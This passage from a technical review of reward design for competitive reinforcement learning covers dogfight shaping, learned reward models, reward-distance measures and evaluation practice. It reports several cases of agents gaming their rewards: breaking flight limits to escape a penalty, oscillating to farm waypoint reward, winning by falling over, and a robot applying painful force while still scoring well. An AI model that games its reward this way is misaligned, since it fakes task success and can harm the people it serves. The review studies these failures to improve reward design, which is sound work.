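The experiments are more persuasive. An aircraft can win without firing, by getting 200–3,000 m from its opponent with both its antenna train angle and its aspect angle below 60°. The paper calls the original reward sparse, but it combines a reward for the result with a penalty at every step. In the easier experiment, the opponent flew straight and level, and each agent flew 10,000 test episodes from each of four starting positions.

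| Starting position | Original reward only | Geometric penalty always on | Homotopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Head-on | 73.3% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Disadvantageous | 6.6% | 0% | 98.4% |

The agent with the permanent penalty failed from almost every starting position except behind its opponent. From the neutral position, it hardly ever won, yet its episodes averaged 23 seconds, against 33 for the homotopy agent. Breaking the flight limits ends an episode, so the agent may have learned to break them quickly to escape the penalty.

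In self-play the differences were smaller. Over 100,000 fights per pairing, the homotopy agent won between 61% and 81% of decisive fights against the other two agents, averaging 67.4%. These percentages exclude draws, which made up 35–50% of its fights against the agent trained on the original reward alone. The agent with the permanent penalty did better here than against the straight-flying target, winning about 60% of decisive fights against the original-reward agent. All these results compare one trained agent per method, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training.

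### Borrowing skills without the dense reward

Some designs never give the main agent the dense reward. *Action Guidance* (2020) trains an auxiliary agent on a shaped reward and a main agent on the result of the match. Early in training, the main agent sometimes takes the auxiliary agent's actions, so it experiences wins it could not yet achieve alone. The main agent learned to play the full game of microRTS, a small strategy game, against a random opponent. Its reward never changes, but its early experience still depends on the auxiliary agent's behavior.

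If there are competent players to copy, recordings of their games can serve the same purpose as an early dense reward. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (2024) describes training a policy to imitate existing programs and then improving it on wins and losses alone. The same recordings also train the value function to predict wins, which avoids the outdated value estimates that a sudden change of reward causes.

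### Letting a program learn the shaping reward

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the designer's formula with a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation and action. Training alternates between letting the agents learn from the network's rewards and adjusting the network. For each adjustment, the program samples pairs of short recordings and changes the network so that the recording with more original reward also gets more learned reward. The agents train only on the learned reward, so there is no weight to anneal.

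They prove that this leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if the learned reward ranks every possible trajectory as the original does and the environment is deterministic. Both conditions are demanding, and the second matters a great deal in adversarial games, because when chance or an unpredictable opponent affects the result, the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the best policy. For example, payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss rank outcomes in the same order as payoffs of 1, 0.9 and −1. But suppose an aircraft can either take a certain draw or make an attack that ends in a win or a loss. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50% with the first set of payoffs, and above 95% with the second.

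Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on cooperative path-finding, in which agents on a grid travel to a series of goals without colliding. Agents earned the original reward for each waypoint they reached on a planned route, but received it only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, agents trained with ARMS collected a total reward of 2,156, compared with 1,307 for potential-based shaping and 1,213 for no shaping.

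The agents with that high total moved back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward about half the time, and reached almost no goals. All 16 together averaged roughly one goal per two episodes. Raising the setting that controls exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 increased this to about eight goals per episode. On new maps, the retrained agents also collided less than agents trained with either alternative. ARMS learns from the original reward, so any loophole in that reward carries over. A true win-loss reward would have fewer loopholes, but Abboud and Gal did not test one, or any game with opponents.

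Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, in *Learning to Shape Rewards Using a Game of Two Partners*, treat reward shaping as a game between two learners. A Controller learns the task, and a Shaper decides in which states to add a reward and how large to make it. The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches rarely visited states, minus a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches shaping on. The penalty encourages the Shaper to add rewards only where they help most.

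The shaping reward is aₜ − aₜ₋₁/γ, where aₜ is the amount the Shaper chooses at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 now is followed by a penalty of about 1.01 at the next step, which cancels it after discounting. The amounts cancel over an episode, much as in potential-based shaping, if the program sets them to zero whenever the shaping switches on or off.

Mguni and colleagues claim that the optimal policy stays the same, that both learners converge, and that after enough training the Controller does at least as well as it would without the Shaper. The convergence proof covers value estimates built from a fixed set of functions, but the experiments used neural networks. In a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Shaper learned to steer the Controller away from the easy goal. The method clearly beat the best competing method on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards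 and on the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario.

None of these tasks has an opponent, and the proofs assume that the Controller's environment follows fixed rules. In self-play, each improvement by the opponent would change those rules for both the Controller and the Shaper. A designer could keep the rules fixed for a period by freezing the opponent, but the Shaper would then learn which shaping rewards work against that opponent, and might have to start again when the opponent changes.

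## Testing and justifying a reward design

Whether a person wrote a reward or a program learned it, a reviewer should ask for evidence that it works. Reviewers can find some faults without training an agent, because many bad rewards give a higher return to a plainly worse episode. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight quick checks for such faults and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars.

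### Ranking episodes before training

One way to test a reward is to check that it gives a higher return to a car that stays parked than to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, since everyone would rank the two episodes that way. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine published rewards, and the crash had the higher return under seven of them.

The same check works for a dogfight. Suppose an aircraft receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, plus a bonus for every step it spends behind its opponent, and the discount factor γ is 0.995. The table gives the returns for four episodes under each of two bonus sizes.

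| Episode | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets behind at step 100 and wins at step 120 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Gets behind at step 100 and follows until a draw at step 600 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Never gets behind and draws | 0 | 0 |
| Gets behind at step 100, overshoots at step 400 and loses at step 450 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

With the larger bonus, the loss earns more than the quick win. With the smaller one, the win comes first and the loss last.

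Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, it equals

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the returns rank in the same order as a person does, and Q is the number they rank in the opposite order. Five pairs in the table have an obvious order, since only the two draws are hard to separate. The larger bonus gets two pairs right and three wrong, for a score of −0.2. The smaller bonus gets all five right and scores 1.

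The score reflects only the set of episodes used to compute it. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 episodes gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but they had deliberately chosen varied episodes, using agents partly trained on different rewards. For a dogfight, the set should also include several kinds of opponent.

Ranking single episodes can also miss a reward that encourages too much risk. In a driving example from the same paper, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward still favours driving. To find the limit, a designer can solve for the chance of success p at which driving and parking are equally good:

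10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

This reward therefore favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues calculated this limit for each of the nine published rewards. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by their rough estimate, although one of the nine was for a racing video game. The break-even chances of winning calculated earlier for dogfights are the same kind of limit, and a designer can ask pilots whether they would accept them.

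A perfect score for ranking outcomes does not show that an agent can learn from the reward. For example, the plain win-loss reward ranks every win above every draw, but if untrained agents never win, they never receive the reward for winning.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A reward-distance measure compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called EPIC because judging a reward by the agent trained on it can be misleading. The agent may perform badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or perform well because the test environment doesn't expose the faults of a bad one. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears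 only when A is out of reach.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. For an action a that leads from state s to state s′, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If R contains a shaping term, the term cancels. The next step is to find the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

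Two rewards can be a small EPIC distance apart and still lead to very different behaviour. Suppose one sampled transition in 600 ends a fight, wins and losses are equally common, and the aircraft is behind its opponent in a random half of the transitions. The EPIC distance between the win-loss reward and the same reward with the 0.01 bonus is then only about 0.06, yet with the bonus a loss can earn more than a win. This is possible because the correlation compares rewards one step at a time, while the bonus accumulates over hundreds of steps.

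Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The limit is the distance between the two rewards multiplied by 16/(1 − γ), which is 3,200 at γ = 0.995, and by further factors for the reward's size and the choice of sample. In this example, the limit is too loose to rule anything out.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of measures of the distance between rewards that also account for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, one such measure correlated at 0.86 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

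STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, because sampling errors added up. The reward with the opposite goal had an estimated distance of 1.71. Such estimates can help a designer rank candidate rewards, but they can't be used to prove that two rewards are equivalent.

Neither measure determines whether two rewards define the same game. For STARC, the opponent's policy is part of the environment, so a distance of zero against one policy may not stay zero as the opponent learns. Skalse and colleagues leave multi-agent settings to future work.

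An EPIC distance of zero for every player, over all possible transitions, is more informative because it means the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, neither of which affects the equilibria. Few other changes are guaranteed to preserve them. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows that, when each player's payoffs are transformed separately, only multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant preserve the equilibria of every game.

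A small nonzero distance gives no such assurance, and one player's distance doesn't measure the effect of changes to the other player's reward. In the earlier pursuit example, a bonus for the pursuer changed how often the evader went left, even though the evader's reward hadn't changed and its distance was therefore zero.

Two rewards can produce the same play in a test and still define different games, so observing how trained agents play does not settle the question either. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Many different payoffs make it an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, but some of them remove other equilibria of the original game or add new ones.

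### Logging each term during training

During training, the designer should record the return from each reward term separately, along with the win rate against fixed opponents. The air-combat simulator by Sun and Tan supports both, and its scripted agents can serve as the fixed opponents.

Suppose the average return rises from 40 to 70 while the win rate stays at 55%. If the logged position term rose from 32 to 62 and the result term stayed the same, the agent is learning to hold good positions for longer without winning more fights. If the total return had stayed flat too, the fault would more likely be in the learning algorithm or in exploration.

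The size of a reward term can be a poor measure of its effect on the agent's behaviour. A constant bonus at every step of a fixed-length fight can make up most of the return without affecting what the agent learns. A much smaller term can determine the agent's behaviour if it is the only one that differs between two actions. The log should include each term's average and how much it varies between episodes. Even a complete log won't reveal that an agent is winning through a fault in the simulator, because its return and win rate rise together.

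Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each. They examined in detail eight driving papers that used shaping. None described the two rewards separately, and only three reported any return. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because of its reward or because the algorithm had not optimised it well.

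### Judging the trained agents

Scoring agents with one of the rewards being compared favours the agents trained on that reward. Bates and colleagues avoided this by counting compromised machines, whichever reward the agents were trained on. In a dogfight, the equivalent is to count wins, losses and draws under the same weapon rules for all agents.

A policy can earn a reasonable score and still behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises it. On humanoid tasks that included walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's standard reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much.

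Problems can also go unnoticed in recordings, partly because force is hard to judge from video. In the same study, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. For a dogfight, a reviewer should ask for recordings of typical wins and losses, and for measurements such as collisions, closest distances and the load on the airframe.

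A designer can find out which reward terms matter by removing them one at a time and retraining. This test can make a term look unimportant when another term has the same effect. For example, if a penalty for low altitude and a bonus for survival both discourage crashes, removing either may have no effect, even though removing both leads to frequent crashes. The designer should therefore also test removing overlapping terms together.

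Each version of the reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. Ten thousand fights between two agents give a precise measure of those two agents but little evidence of how well agents from another run with the same reward would perform. Suppose five agents trained on one reward win 90%, 85%, 80%, 40% and 30% of their fights against a fixed opponent. The mean is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval for the reward's mean win rate runs from about 30% to 100%, however many fights each agent plays.

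### How many fights are enough

The number of fights does matter when the question is which of two particular agents is better. In the drone races described earlier, the sparse competitive policy beat the solo dense policy on the complex track in 42 of 50 simulated races and two of three real ones. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

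where p is the observed share of wins, n is the number of races, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 42 wins in 50, this gives about 71% to 92%, so the policy is clearly better in simulation. For two wins in three, it gives about 21% to 94%, which includes the possibility that the policy would lose most races.

With the same share of wins in 500 races, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 87%. Comparing two nearly equal agents takes many more fights than comparing two unequal ones. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 380 fights.

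The formula assumes that the races are independent. If both policies are deterministic and every race starts the same way, 50 races may be one race repeated 50 times. The designer should vary the starting positions and swap sides. With many pairings, about one in twenty 95% intervals will be wrong by chance. The designer should also report draws in a separate column, because a policy with 50 wins and 50 losses plays very differently from one with 50 wins and 50 draws.

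### Cross-play and cycles

Agents that train together adapt to each other, so a fair comparison needs cross-play, meaning matches between agents from separate training runs. The results should appear as a full table, because a single average can mislead. Suppose three agents have these win rates:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% |
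| C | 90% | 10% | – |

Every pairing is lopsided, but the three agents look equal because each averages 50%. Suppose the designer adds two more agents that play exactly like B and win half their fights against B and each other. A's average rises to 70% and C's falls to 30% only because the mix of opponents has changed, while B and the two new agents each average 50%. C still beats A in nine fights out of ten, although A now seems to be the best agent and C the worst.

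Cross-play is especially important for dense rewards that both sides can collect. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that self-play in a zero-sum game pushes agents to find each other's weaknesses and therefore to fix their own. When agents share interests, they avoid exploiting each other's weaknesses because that would lower the shared reward, so both remain fragile. Two aircraft that earn reward by circling together could have the same problem, doing well against each other but badly against any other opponent.

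### Training a fresh opponent

A cross-play table covers only the strategies of the agents in it. To look for strategies outside the table, the designer can freeze an agent and train a new opponent to beat it. The earlier experiment did this and produced a blocker that won by falling over.

Freihaut and Ramponi use a measure that makes the purpose of this test exact. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by changing its own policy alone. For a set of policies ν, it is the largest value of

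Vᵢ(π, ν₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(ν)

over all players i and all new policies π, where Vᵢ is player i's expected return and ν₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The gap is zero if the policies form a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

In a symmetric dogfight with no draws and payoffs of +1 and −1, an agent that fights its own copy has an expected return of 0, if we ignore discounting. If a fresh opponent beats the agent 80% of the time, the opponent's expected return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap is therefore at least 0.6, and a better opponent might reveal a larger one.

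For the same reason, an opponent's failure to beat an agent is weak evidence that the agent is robust. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained stronger attackers for simulated robot contests by adjusting the reward according to whether similar states had led to wins or losses (*Improving Adversarial Training for Two-Player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, 2025). An agent that survives an older attack may lose to one of these attackers. A reviewer should ask how long each new opponent trained, how many training runs the designer tried, and whether the same method beats agents with known weaknesses.

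The fresh opponent can use a shaping reward to learn faster, but its goal must be to win. If it learns only to reduce the agent's geometric return, it may simply fly away. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because an agent acts against its own interest in the original game to lower another agent's reward. When the test compares several rewards, the agents trained on each should face opponents with the same training budget.

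### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

All of these tests can favour a reward that suits only the algorithm used to develop it. Designers usually train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this process in a small grid world. The agent has to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

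They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the time agents spent without hunger. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reordered the rewards almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards, the rank correlations between pairs of four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Low correlations could come partly from noise, since many rewards may work about equally well. But when Booth and colleagues retested rewards whose results had differed widely, using up to 1,000 more training runs per setting, the differences remained. In the first round of tests, one reward led to a total score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

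They then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward and choose an algorithm. In 53% of cases, the best policy for the submitted reward failed at the original task in at least one layout of the grid. The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up over an episode. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever. A reward for staying behind an opponent can fail in the same way.

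Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had fitted it too closely to their chosen setup. This count uses a broad definition that includes anyone who had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if their final choice did better with the other two. The study covers only one simple task with no opponent. In self-play, a designer could also fit the reward to a particular set of opponents.

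Later studies tested ways to help designers. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards, most of them taken from or based on Booth's study. Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the alignment coefficient.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had 11 practitioners, in two groups, set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Both groups could see the returns for each pair of episodes, and the only difference was that one group also saw the coefficient, a summary score. Agents trained on that group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, against 20% for the other group. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit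 is very uncertain.

An automated search can still fit a reward to one setup. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 variations on how a language model proposes and revises rewards, and only four clearly helped across tasks. It also checked that its own two methods, which were developed on a few tasks, still ranked first and second when those tasks were left out. A designer of dogfight rewards can likewise reserve one learning algorithm and several opponents for the final test.

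### The grounds for choosing a reward

Some papers justify their rewards by convention. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*, for example, reused an established air-combat score. Reusing a score makes results easier to compare, but one that suits following an aircraft may not suit shooting it down.

Faster learning is a better reason for choosing a reward design if the paper measures it, but it doesn't show that the agent will be stronger at the end of training. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance an agent can reach. A designer who watches only the early results would miss this.

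Deciding what counts as success requires expert judgement. Tasbas and colleagues relied on it when they defined the aim of air combat as staying behind the opponent. Expert judgement is much less reliable for setting the reward's numerical values, as Booth's participants showed. Weights described as chosen "empirically" were usually set by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separate shaping reward, but they accept it for the reward that defines the task only if the tests have changed the designer's understanding of the task.

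A controlled comparison gives the strongest justification for a reward design because it changes only the reward. The network-defence experiments of Bates and colleagues came close to this standard. The results of such a comparison still apply only to the algorithms, opponents and training budgets it includes.

### What to report

Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. A paper on an adversarial game should give at least the following:

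- the complete reward formula, including weights, the discount factor, the length of a time step, and the payoffs for draws, timeouts and mutual destruction;
- which terms state the goal and which are shaping, with the return from each;
- the episodes used for ranking checks, including risky choices, and any pairs that the returns rank wrongly;
- how many versions of the reward the designer tried, and how the final one performs with an algorithm that played no part in the tuning;
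- the win rate against fixed opponents during training, plotted beside each reward term;
- results for every training run, and for versions with terms removed;
- wins, draws and losses for every cross-play pairing, with intervals;
- the training budget and best result of the fresh opponents.
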